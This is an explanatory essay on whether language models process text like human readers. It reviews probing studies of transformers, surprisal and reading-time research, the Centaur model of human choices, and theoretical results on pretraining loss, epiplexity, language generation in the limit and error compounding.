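Understanding a sentence seems to require revising how we read earlier words in light of later ones. In "To fish, you need a rod", the word "fish" is a verb, while in "To fish, you are a giant", it is a noun. A reader can tell which it is only from the later words, and a masked transformer can't go back and change what it computed at "fish". Klein infers that the model's format is at most linear, and therefore that the model doesn't process language as people do.

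In his view, the model instead emulates an automaton that could have produced the corpus. Each word moves the automaton to a new state, and the transformer computes the whole series of states with the kind of shortcuts Liu and colleagues described. This task needs only a list of words as input and a list of states as output. The automaton doesn't have to resemble anything in a human head, because many different automata can produce the same finite texts.

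The argument's weak step is inferring a linear format from substring invariance. A parser that keeps a stack of unfinished phrases builds trees, yet it satisfies substring invariance because it passes through one state per word, and its state after four words never depends on the fifth. Its later states can still record new information about earlier words, just as someone taking notes in ink, one per word, can write on reaching "rod" that "fish" was a verb, without erasing anything.

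Klein concedes that this is possible if later positions carry information about the whole tree so far. But he sees no obvious mechanism for it in a transformer, since every position would have to support arbitrarily complex structures. The dispute is therefore an empirical one about what trained transformers store and where they store it.

### Where transformers store phrase structure

Two years before Klein archived his draft, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) looked for such a mechanism in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented grammars with seven levels, in which each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below. The bottom level contains only the digits 1, 2 and 3, and the resulting strings can be up to 729 digits long. The strings are also ambiguous because the same few digits can come from different rules, so a reader has to consider much more of the string to identify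 the phrases.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to predict the next digit. The models never saw the trees. The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could read from the last layer which phrase each digit belonged to, at five levels of the tree. For the hardest grammar and a model with rotary positions, the probe was right 93 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the level, compared with 45 to 71 percent on an untrained transformer.

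The location of this information matters most for Klein's argument. The numbers at the last digit of a phrase and at the positions right next to it were enough to identify the phrases that ended there. Klein had conceded that this arrangement would work.

The attention patterns also suggest that the model parses by *dynamic programming*, which means solving a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones. Attention from the end of one phrase favoured the ends of adjacent phrases, even after the researchers subtracted the general preference for certain distances. A standard parsing method of this kind needs exactly these connections. Suppose the first five digits form a phrase of type B, the next four form a phrase of type C, and a rule lets B followed by C form an A. A model that has stored "B" at position 5 can look it up from position 9 and combine it with the C to form an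 A from all nine digits.

A comparison with DeBERTa counts against the idea that masking is the obstacle. DeBERTa is a transformer that lets every position attend to later ones, so it can revise what it has computed at "fish". Yet on the hardest grammar, the probe identified the largest phrases only 78 percent of the time in DeBERTa, compared with 94 percent in the masked model. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this gap to DeBERTa's training task, filling in missing symbols, which a model can often do from the nearby ones.

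These results show that the information is present and in a convenient place, but not that the model uses it to choose the next digit. The grammars also have a fixed depth, so the results don't show that a transformer can handle arbitrarily complex trees, though ordinary sentences don't require that. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a grammar derived from parsed English sentences was too easy for their purposes, since transformers with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. A later paper, *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), describes how such learning happens. Networks group short strings that play the same role in the task, then group the groups, reconstructing the tree from the bottom up.

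Klein's claim that a transformer's format is at most linear therefore looks wrong, even for small models. His conclusion could still be right, because these experiments don't show that people parse sentences by the same method. He also limits his claims to very simple models, takes his examples from OpenAI's first GPT, and considers one pass at a time. A model that writes intermediate steps can include a new reading of "fish" in them and use it in later passes. In an August 2025 note, Klein said he stood by the general argument but wasn't entirely happy with the draft.

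Chomsky separately objects that language models learn impossible languages as well as real ones. This objection concerns how a system acquires language, and *LLMs and Human Cognition* points out that a model could acquire language differently from people and still process it much as they do.

### Predicting text better than readers can

If models processed text as readers do, the same words should be hard for both to predict. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) cast doubt on whether they are. It compared people with models on their first guesses and on the probabilities they gave, and people did worse on both measures than even fairly small models of the time. But people never practise guessing tokens, so reading times offer a fairer comparison.

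Readers spend longer on unexpected words. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, the same −log p used as the penalty in pretraining. They first predict reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and frequency, then add a model's surprisal and see how much the fit improves. A large improvement suggests that the model's predictions resemble a reader's.

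For years, better language models fitted people's reading times better, but in 2023 Oh and Schuler reported that larger models fitted them worse. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), which reports the same problem with brain scans, explains that the larger models were better at predicting rare words, so their surprisal was low at words where people still slowed down. For example, a model trained on much of the web may predict a minor politician's surname that most readers would not expect. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a related bias, in which larger models underestimate the time people spend on names and overestimate the time they spend on function words such as "of". *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects the explanation that the larger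 models fitted worse because they had seen the test passages in training.

Later work complicated the conclusion that larger models are less human-like. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues noted in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) that previous studies had used only the last layer. They applied each model's output step to the numbers in its earlier layers, which gives the predictions the model would make if it stopped there. Across 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters, earlier layers of the larger models fit human data at least as well as smaller models did.

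Which layers best predicted reading times depended on the task. When people read stories one word at a time by pressing a button, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit to their reading times more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When people read the same stories in the Maze task, which has them choose between two possible next words, the last fifth improved the fit about twenty times as much as the first. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to fast stages of human reading and later layers to slower ones.

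However, larger models also have more layers, up to 64 in this study, and so more chances for one of them to fit. Early layers may also fit reading times well simply because both the layers and human readers are sensitive to how common words and short phrases are, which requires little similarity in the rest of the process. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds the best fit in models whose predictions resemble counts of short word sequences, and cites evidence that word frequency alone explains much of surprisal's effect on reading time.

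Predicting text better is a different goal from resembling a reader more closely. The text records what the writer put next, which a reader doesn't know in advance. A system that keeps getting better at predicting text will eventually expect words that no reader would.

### Centaur and its critics

A model can also learn from records of how people behave. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) further trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns what each one pays. The training scored the model only on its predictions of participants' choices.

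The researchers tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants it had not seen. They scored each model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent. Centaur also did better than the psychologists' model when a familiar task used magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when another used three slot machines instead of two.

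Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics replied that it might be predicting choices without using the task. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a record of past choices helps predict the next one. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform the psychologists' models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it didn't have the past choices.

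Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Without the instructions, Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models on all four tasks. Given only the past choices, it outperformed them on two. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J, Centaur didn't follow it and again outperformed the other models on all four. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, though all three changes made its predictions worse.

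The test with the letter J is weaker than it looks because the transcript still showed a participant who often chose other letters. A good predictor of that person should predict more such choices, regardless of the instructions. The other two tests are harder to dismiss, but they cover only four tasks.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version with eight smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84 percent of their advantage over random guessing without the instructions. When the researchers also replaced details of what participants saw with vague phrases, such as "a shape" for "a small white triangle", the models predicted worse than random guessing. Their predictions were worse still when only the choices and a minimal instruction remained. Some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar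 wording, but the models clearly relied on more than past choices.

The order of earlier rounds also affected the predictions only where it should. Shuffling the rounds made little difference when participants picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, but it changed the predictions in an experiment where each new offer depended on the participant's last answer.

To match a human process, a model must use the same information as a person, but that is not enough. Human processes also have limits, and these are a better test. Most people can repeat back only about seven digits. A news story in Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the absence of even the most basic constraints of human cognition. A transformer's attention can retrieve any token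 in the context, so nothing in its design makes the ninth digit much harder to recall than the third. Training on human choices can teach a model to imitate a limit in familiar experiments without giving it the memory that causes the limit in people.

Good predictions also don't single out one mechanism. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of the tasks but no training on it. These models fit the human data nearly as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Binz and colleagues had also reported that Centaur's internal numbers predicted activity in brain scans better than Llama's, but Da Pelo and colleagues found similarly high alignment in models without the special training.

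*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, arguing that Centaur could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a human mind produced them. Oh and Gobet accept that their models propose no mechanism and so are not theories of cognition. They recommend using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, so that psychologists can see how far an explanatory theory falls short.

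### Models that predict people less well after training

A much larger dataset has since shown that the later stages of training make models worse at predicting human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,000 people. In almost every direct comparison, a base model predicted the responses better than a version of it further trained as an assistant, as a reasoning model or on images. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but further training worsened their predictions more.

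The differences are small. For assistant training, the gap rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. But the direction is the one you would expect given what each training stage rewards. People make systematic reasoning errors, so a model that stops making them becomes a worse model of people. Further training doesn't always have this effect, since Centaur predicted choices in new experiments better than its base model did.

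The same study found that telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and other details made almost no difference to its predictions of that person's choices. Predicting what people in general do may therefore require little understanding of how any individual thinks.

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested individual thinking more directly, using the papers of 217 AI researchers. A model had to reconstruct how a researcher would approach the subject of a recent paper, from the motivation to the solution. The researcher's earlier papers were on different topics, so copying their methods or vocabulary would not help much. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the results from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for whether an answer framed the problem as the researcher would.

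| What the model received about the researcher | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| A different researcher's earlier work | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| The researcher's own earlier work on other topics | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| The researcher's other papers on the same topic | 3.55 | 4.07 |
| The reasoning from the paper itself | 3.77 | 4.29 |

Giving the models a researcher's earlier work on other topics did not improve their results on this measure compared with telling them nothing about the researcher. It helped slightly on other measures, such as avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised. Papers on the same topic helped much more, which suggests that the models reused the content of those papers and learned little about the researcher's way of thinking that they could apply to new problems.

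The benchmark is imprecise, though. A model that received the actual reasoning still scored only 3.77 or 4.29, so either the models used it badly or the judge was unreliable. Introductions to scientific papers are also polished with help from coauthors and reviewers, and they may leave out most of how the researcher found the idea. Gu et al. don't report how well the researcher's close colleague would do at the same task.

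### Intelligence without a human process

None of this shows that language models lack intelligence, since an intelligent system need not think as people do, as Block's imaginary Martians illustrate. Gilestro defines intelligence by what a system can do, as the capacity to achieve goals through flexible behaviour in a wide range of environments, especially new ones. On his account, an objection to how a system works can be valid in a particular case, but it does not justify dismissing every success.

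He draws a comparison with his own field, insect cognition. Bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for a reward by watching a trained bee move the farthest of several balls. When the observers were tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead. Bumblebee brains have about a million neurons and are organised very differently from ours, but the bees still seem to have solved the problem flexibly, and the difference in process doesn't count against that.

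Da Pelo and colleagues compare language models to aeroplanes, which don't explain how birds fly because they fly by a different mechanism. Centaur's critics are likewise right that a model can predict what people do without explaining how they do it. But aeroplanes do fly, so the comparison also supports the view that a model can share a human ability while working differently. Klein makes a similar point using hummingbirds and butterflies, which evolved long tongues separately because both feed on nectar. He thinks people and language models have also learned to use the same language by different means.

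The process still matters for judging intelligence as Gilestro defines it, because it affects how a model performs in new situations. An estimate and a last digit are enough to find 36 + 59 because the estimate only has to narrow the sum to a range of ten. For two twenty-digit numbers, an estimate that precise would already contain nearly the whole answer, so finding the last digit separately would save almost no work. The child's method of carrying digits works for numbers of any length, and a model that can write out its steps can use it too.

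## What learning from unlimited human text would converge to

Trained models' errors may come from too little text, too little computing power or the training goal itself. One way to separate these causes is to ask what pretraining would produce with unlimited text. Part of the answer follows from the formula for the loss, the average penalty that pretraining lowers.

### The lowest possible loss

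Let p(x) be the probability that a text x occurs in human writing, and q(x) the probability that a model gives it. The loss is the sum of two terms:

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x))

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra penalty for using the wrong probabilities.

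Suppose people complete "For breakfast I had" with "toast" half the time, and with "eggs" or "cereal" a quarter of the time each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. A model that gives "eggs" a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each has a loss of 1.75 bits. Training can remove the extra 0.25 bits but not the 1.5, because people eat different breakfasts.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities are those of human text. Human text has many writers, so p is a mixture. If writer a produces a share w_a of all text, then

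p(x) = Σ w_a p_a(x)

A perfect predictor of this mixture would match the particular writer rather than an average person, because the earlier text gives evidence about who is writing. Suppose half of all pages of sums come from careful writers, who get 99 percent of answers right, and half from careless writers, who get 60 percent right. Before any answers appear, the predictor should assign a 79.5 percent probability to the next one being right. This rises to about 84 percent after one right answer and falls to about 61 percent after one wrong answer. As before, the predictor needs a belief state, in this case over writers. Even if it could do every sum on the page, its output would contain as many mistakes as the writers' own.

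A model can reach this minimum only if some setting of its parameters produces p. A transformer with a fixed number of layers may have no such setting, in which case the best it can do is the distribution with the smallest divergence among those it can produce. Even reaching the minimum doesn't determine how a model continues an opening that nobody would ever write, because the loss counts only text that occurs.

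### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model may need more than human intelligence to reach the lowest loss. The loss is lowest when the model matches human text, but predicting that text may require abilities that the writer did not need.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives a hash and then the input that produced it. A hash function scrambles its input into a string of fixed length. The calculation is quick, but there is no known practical way to reverse a good hash function except to try inputs until one fits. The writer of such a list chooses an input, computes its hash and prints the hash first, so a predictor given only the hash has to recover the input. Similarly, a person can multiply two primes and write "2021, 43, 47", but a predictor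 given only "2021" has to factorise it. Yudkowsky grants that a GPT model obviously wouldn't be able to do this for large primes.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce, though to a lesser degree. Scientists learn the result of an experiment by running it, but someone predicting their paper has to foresee the result. A writer can spend an hour on a rap verse that a language model has to predict with one forward pass per token. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting those mistakes requires knowing which ones a particular person is likely to make.

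These examples show that the training goal keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. An ideal predictor would invert the hashes, and it would show this by completing a new line of the list correctly. But its output would not show all its abilities. If a page began with an unsolved math problem, for example, the predictor would usually continue with the kind of failed attempt that people write.

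Arguments about this limit are much less informative about real models. Commenters on the post objected that the minimum of a loss function doesn't tell you how low a loss a particular system can reach. One pointed out that practically every task, including playing chess and calculating the digits of pi, has room above human performance, so that room alone cannot show that training will produce superhuman ability.

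The hash example is also a poor guide to learning, because inverting a strong hash can't be learned gradually. Each bit of chemistry a model learns improves its guess about an experiment and lowers the loss a little, whereas partial knowledge of how to invert the hash may not improve its guess at all.

Yudkowsky also thinks it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as people do, since predicting text is different from being a person, and harder. One commenter replied that only the difference should matter here, not the difficulty. That seems right, but models trained on a different task could still be partly similar to people. For example, some models' early layers match people's reading times.

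### What a learner with limited computing power can extract

The entropy H(p) is the lowest loss a reader with unlimited computing power can achieve. Suppose a page contains a random 128-bit input followed by its 256-bit hash. A reader who knows the hash function has a loss of 128 bits on the input and zero on the hash.

If the hash comes first, an unlimited reader still has a total penalty of only 128 bits, because there are at most 2^128 possible hashes and each almost certainly belongs to a single input. A reader with realistic limits can't distinguish the hash from 256 random bits or invert it to recover the input, so its total penalty is 256 + 128 = 384 bits.

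Shannon's theory gives the same total for both orders because it does not account for the computation required. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove that the order matters for any reader limited to polynomial time, if certain one-way functions exist. They propose *epiplexity* as a measure of how much structure such a reader can extract from data.

The definition imagines sending a dataset X to someone in two parts. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and then the data in a code based on those probabilities. The program must run within a time limit T. The best program makes the total length as small as possible:

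|P| + E[log(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and E is the average over the datasets the source might produce. The epiplexity is the length of the best program, and the other term, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures everything that still looks random to the learner.

A string that alternates 0 and 1 has very little entropy or epiplexity. Random bits have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every string the same probability. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks the same as random bits to a learner with limited computation, even though a short program produced it.

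To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a network on the data and add up how far the loss at each step exceeds its final value. If the loss is 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits on successive batches, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. The estimate is zero if the loss never falls, small if it falls immediately, and large if it falls over many steps. A slower and more rigorous method usually ranks datasets in a similar order.

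One experiment measured epiplexity using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and its two neighbours' values. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps under three rules that are about equally simple to write down. They quickly learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, which therefore had the highest epiplexity.

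These results bear on whether a model trained on human data can learn anything that was absent from the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited learner can, contrary to the common argument that a model can at best match that process. They borrow Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that reveals the criminal at the end. A reader who predicts the name has to infer it from the evidence, while the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the evidence afterwards.

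Their experiments reproduce this situation. In one, a program made a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows another, generated 512 symbols from it, and hid part of the table. A transformer received the rest of the table and then predicted the symbols. Its final loss matched that of a method that uses the visible part and estimates the hidden part from the symbols so far. The program never estimated anything, so the transformer had learned a procedure that the source did not contain.

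Hiding cells from the starting row of rule 30, however, made the computation needed to learn the task grow exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This pattern fits a model that tries every possible value of the hidden cells and discards those that don't match. So the experiments support Yudkowsky's argument where there is a practical way to infer the hidden cause, but a real model has little hope of inferring it where the only way is to try every possibility.

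Limited computing power can also lead a model away from the process behind the data. Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting rule 54 many steps ahead. With little compute, transformers did best by predicting the final row directly, probably by learning how different moving patterns travel and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, they did better by writing out the intermediate rows, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the model could now apply the rule repeatedly. The direct method used less computation but needed a more complicated description.

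Finzi and colleagues prove, again assuming one-way functions, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which they acknowledge is far slower than the growth they see in natural data. They think it likely, but do not prove, that the best model can exceed the program that generated the data by an unlimited amount. A model that learns more than the generating process contained does not necessarily surpass human intelligence, since attentive readers can also solve murder mysteries.

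Epiplexity seems to measure something that helps with new tasks. Models that saw the final position of a chess game before its moves had a harder prediction task and higher epiplexity than models that saw the moves first. After further training, the two did equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first models were much better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural datasets, web text had more epiplexity than an equal number of tokens of chess games or images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random to the learner.

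*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested epiplexity on 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Models trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better later, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and prediction error. The correlation for time-bounded entropy was only −0.08. Epiplexity was less reliable for choosing among similar programs. In two of three searches for a better program, the final program gave better results than an intermediate one with higher epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues likewise warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure a model learns will suit any particular task.

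### Generating from a source without identifying it

Even a learner with unlimited computing power may be unable to work out the source of its examples. Mark Gold formalized this problem in 1967. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a list that the learner knows. The adversary then presents strings from that language one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a language from the list and is never told whether the guess is right. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if its guesses are correct from some point on.

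Using numbers in place of strings, suppose the source is either all the integers or all the integers from −n upward, for some n ≥ 0. After the examples 3, −2, 0 and 7, the source could be the integers from −2 upward, from −3 upward, from −1,000 upward, or all of them, and no finite sample can determine which.

An adversary can exploit this to defeat any learner. It presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and upward". If the learner never makes that guess, the adversary continues forever, and the learner fails to identify the source "0 and upward". Once the learner makes the guess, the adversary presents −1 and then more large numbers until the learner guesses "−1 and upward". It then does the same with −2, and so on. If the learner changes its guess each time, every integer eventually appears, so the source is all the integers, but the learner has made infinitely many wrong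 guesses.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) contains the same argument with a larger family of number sequences. Gold also showed that no learner can identify every language that a finite automaton can produce. So even if human text came from a finite automaton, an endless supply of valid examples would not in general be enough to identify it.

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of the problem, the learner only has to output new strings from the source, and it succeeds if every output is valid from some point on. This is easy in the integer example, because one more than the largest number so far is always valid. After 3, −2, 0 and 7, the learner can output 8. It never has to find out whether the source has a smallest number or what that number is.

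They prove that some algorithm can do this for any finite or infinite list of infinite languages. Their method first discards every language that doesn't contain all the examples. It then goes through the rest in order and keeps a language only if it lies inside every surviving language before it, so the kept languages are nested. After each new example, the method considers one more language from the list and generates from the innermost language it has kept.

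To see why this works, suppose the true source is tenth on the list. Any of the first nine languages that does not contain the whole source is missing at least one of the source's strings. That string eventually appears as an example and eliminates the language. The remaining languages all contain the source, so the method keeps the source from then on, and the innermost language is either the source or a part of it, which makes every new string valid.

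For example, suppose the list starts with "all integers", followed by "0 and upward", "−1 and upward", and so on. If the source is all the integers, the innermost language keeps changing as smaller numbers appear, but it always lies inside the source. The method can therefore produce correct output every time even if its hypothesis about the source is always wrong.

This is a precise case of valid output without knowledge of the source. However, the theorem makes the strong assumptions that the source is on the learner's list of candidate languages and that every example is valid. Even then, the learner cannot detect when its mistakes have ended. In practice, human text contains errors, and nobody has a list that is certain to include English. The theorem also doesn't cover how often each valid string should appear, whereas pretraining rewards matching those frequencies.

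### The price in breadth

A generator can remain valid forever while producing only a narrow part of the language. Once 0 has appeared as an example, the integer method outputs only positive numbers, even if the source has infinitely many negative ones. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English generator that repeats a single sentence forever, adding one more "very" each time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method also tends to narrow its output, because it switches to smaller and smaller languages to avoid generating anything invalid.

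In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could eventually produce all the unseen strings of the source language and nothing else. They proved that no generator that writes one token at a time can do this when the list of candidate languages makes it impossible to identify the source from examples. This holds even if the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary.

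To see why, suppose the source is either all the integers or all the integers above some negative number, and that a generator's possible outputs eventually include every unseen number in the source and no others. One could then check whether each of −1, −2, −3 and so on had already been seen or was a possible output. The first number that was neither would be just below the smallest number in the source, and if there were no such number, the source would be all the integers. Checking further down this list after each new example would identify the source in the limit, which is impossible.

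The result depends on a strict definition, under which a model fails if it gives any invalid string a probability above zero. A standard language model gives every string some probability, so it fails no matter how rarely it would produce an invalid one.

Still, in pretraining, KL(p‖q) penalises missing valid text and producing invalid text differently. If a model assigns a probability of one in a million to a kind of text that makes up 1 percent of human writing, the divergence is about 0.12 bits. If it instead assigns 1 percent of its probability to text that nobody would write, but otherwise matches human text perfectly, the divergence is about 0.015 bits. When a model can't match human text exactly, pretraining therefore favours covering too much over covering too little.

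Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that the impossibility disappears if the learner receives examples of strings outside the source as well as inside it. Some algorithm can then achieve full breadth without invalid output for any such list. In the integer problem, it is enough to learn that −5 is valid and −6 is invalid. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply examples of invalid strings to language models.

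Other researchers ask how much of a language a generator can cover when full coverage is impossible. They rank the strings by importance and measure *density*, roughly the share of the top-ranked strings that the generator produces before they appear as examples. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, pointed out that the original method can have a density of zero. They found another method that guarantees at least 1/8, and raised the guarantee to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

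No deterministic method can guarantee more than one half, even if it is given the source, because the adversary can present the most important remaining string at every turn and so take half of the strings. The limit rises to 9/10 for a generator that produces nine strings for each example. Cai and colleagues show that random choices raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, when the adversary must fix the order of the examples in advance.

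Their basic method follows Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, but it considers more languages from the list only after its current guess has gone unrefuted for a long time. It can therefore produce many important strings before narrowing its guess. Examples that refute the current guess then make up a share of the strings that shrinks toward zero.

A generator might cover half of a language overall and still neglect whole topics or styles. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) arrange strings in space and require coverage in every sufficiently large region. The best guarantee then depends on the list of candidate languages. For every number from 0 to 1/2, they construct a list containing a source for which that number is the most coverage any generator can guarantee. In two or more dimensions, a generator that does best for one possible source may have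 to do worse for another.

The positive results carry over to human text better than the negative ones. A method that works against every adversary also works when the examples arrive in a helpful order, as long as its other assumptions hold. But an impossibility proof that relies on an adversary may not apply to text that nobody arranged to make learning fail.

### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

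The same problem affects a stronger claim by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have formally proved that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows too fast for any practical computer. They conclude that any AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys."

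In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build human-like AI from data. She can draw as many examples as she can process, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find an algorithm, with a description no longer than a given length K, that produces human behaviour slightly more often than chance.

For a situation s, let B_s be the set of behaviours that people might display, and B the set of all possible behaviours. The algorithm A has to satisfy

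Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the size of the situation's description, and ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Ingenia needs to do only a little better. Her method also needs only a modest probability of finding such an algorithm. These low requirements are meant to strengthen the result, since anything closer to real human behaviour should be harder.

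The proof relies on a decision problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples of strings labelled 0 or 1, the problem is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Theorists have shown that the problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these samples and test the resulting program on new ones. Beating chance would show that the labels were predictable, and failing to beat it would suggest that they were not. The method would then quickly solve an intractable problem, so it can't exist.

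Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this argument. Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on samples from other sources. The proof works only if the learner must handle every such source, and theorists have known since the 1980s that no efficient learner can be expected to do that.

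Human behaviour is a far narrower source. A person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regular patterns at many scales. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the hardest puzzles in its class are intractable, even though some puzzles in that class have a special form that makes them easy.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would establish false claims. The mathematics doesn't depend on anything specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and conclude that no computer can learn to recognise them, which neural networks learned to do years ago. A defender could object that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while the theorem is about how difficulty grows as inputs get larger. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. The proof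 would also apply to learning whether an image's average brightness is above a threshold, which is easy for images of any size.

Repairing the proof would take a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that data of that kind is hard to learn from. The argument would have to account for *inductive biases*, the assumptions built into a learning method. Image-recognition networks learn quickly partly because their design suits natural images, and a design might suit human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved such a design impossible.

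A defender might instead point to human output that nobody could learn to predict, such as hashes and encrypted messages. Guerzhoy notes that failing to predict the output of a secret code is not an interesting failure. Other people can't predict it either, so the failure is no evidence that a system lacks human-like cognition. People also tend to work through complicated procedures on paper, and data that includes the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from. The theorem requires only a slight advantage over chance on average, so a few unpredictable cases would not make the whole task intractable.

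Guerzhoy's main objection defeats the proof as it stands, and results from trained models add to the doubt about its conclusion. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens picks a plausible next word vastly more often than chance. Centaur and its successors predicted the choices of people who were not in their training data. No single system can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but these results show no sign of the barrier that van Rooij and colleagues describe.

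Passing their test would not show much, because a system can choose human-like behaviour more often than chance without imitating a person well, let alone thinking like one. The loss formula sets a far stricter standard, and a model that met it exactly would match human text completely. Whether a real model can come close depends on how much of the structure in human writing a limited learner can find, and no one has proved how much that is.

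## Whether small prediction errors add up over long outputs

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the human-written text that precedes it. When the model writes an answer, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. It could therefore predict human text almost perfectly, one token at a time, and still go wrong over a long answer.

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun turned this worry into a short calculation. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

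P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, this is about 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 percent for 10,000. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed". He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later in the answer can repair them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. The value of e for a real model is also unclear. The pretraining loss doesn't measure it, because the loss penalizes a model for favoring "eggs" where a person wrote "toast", even though "eggs" is usually not a mistake.

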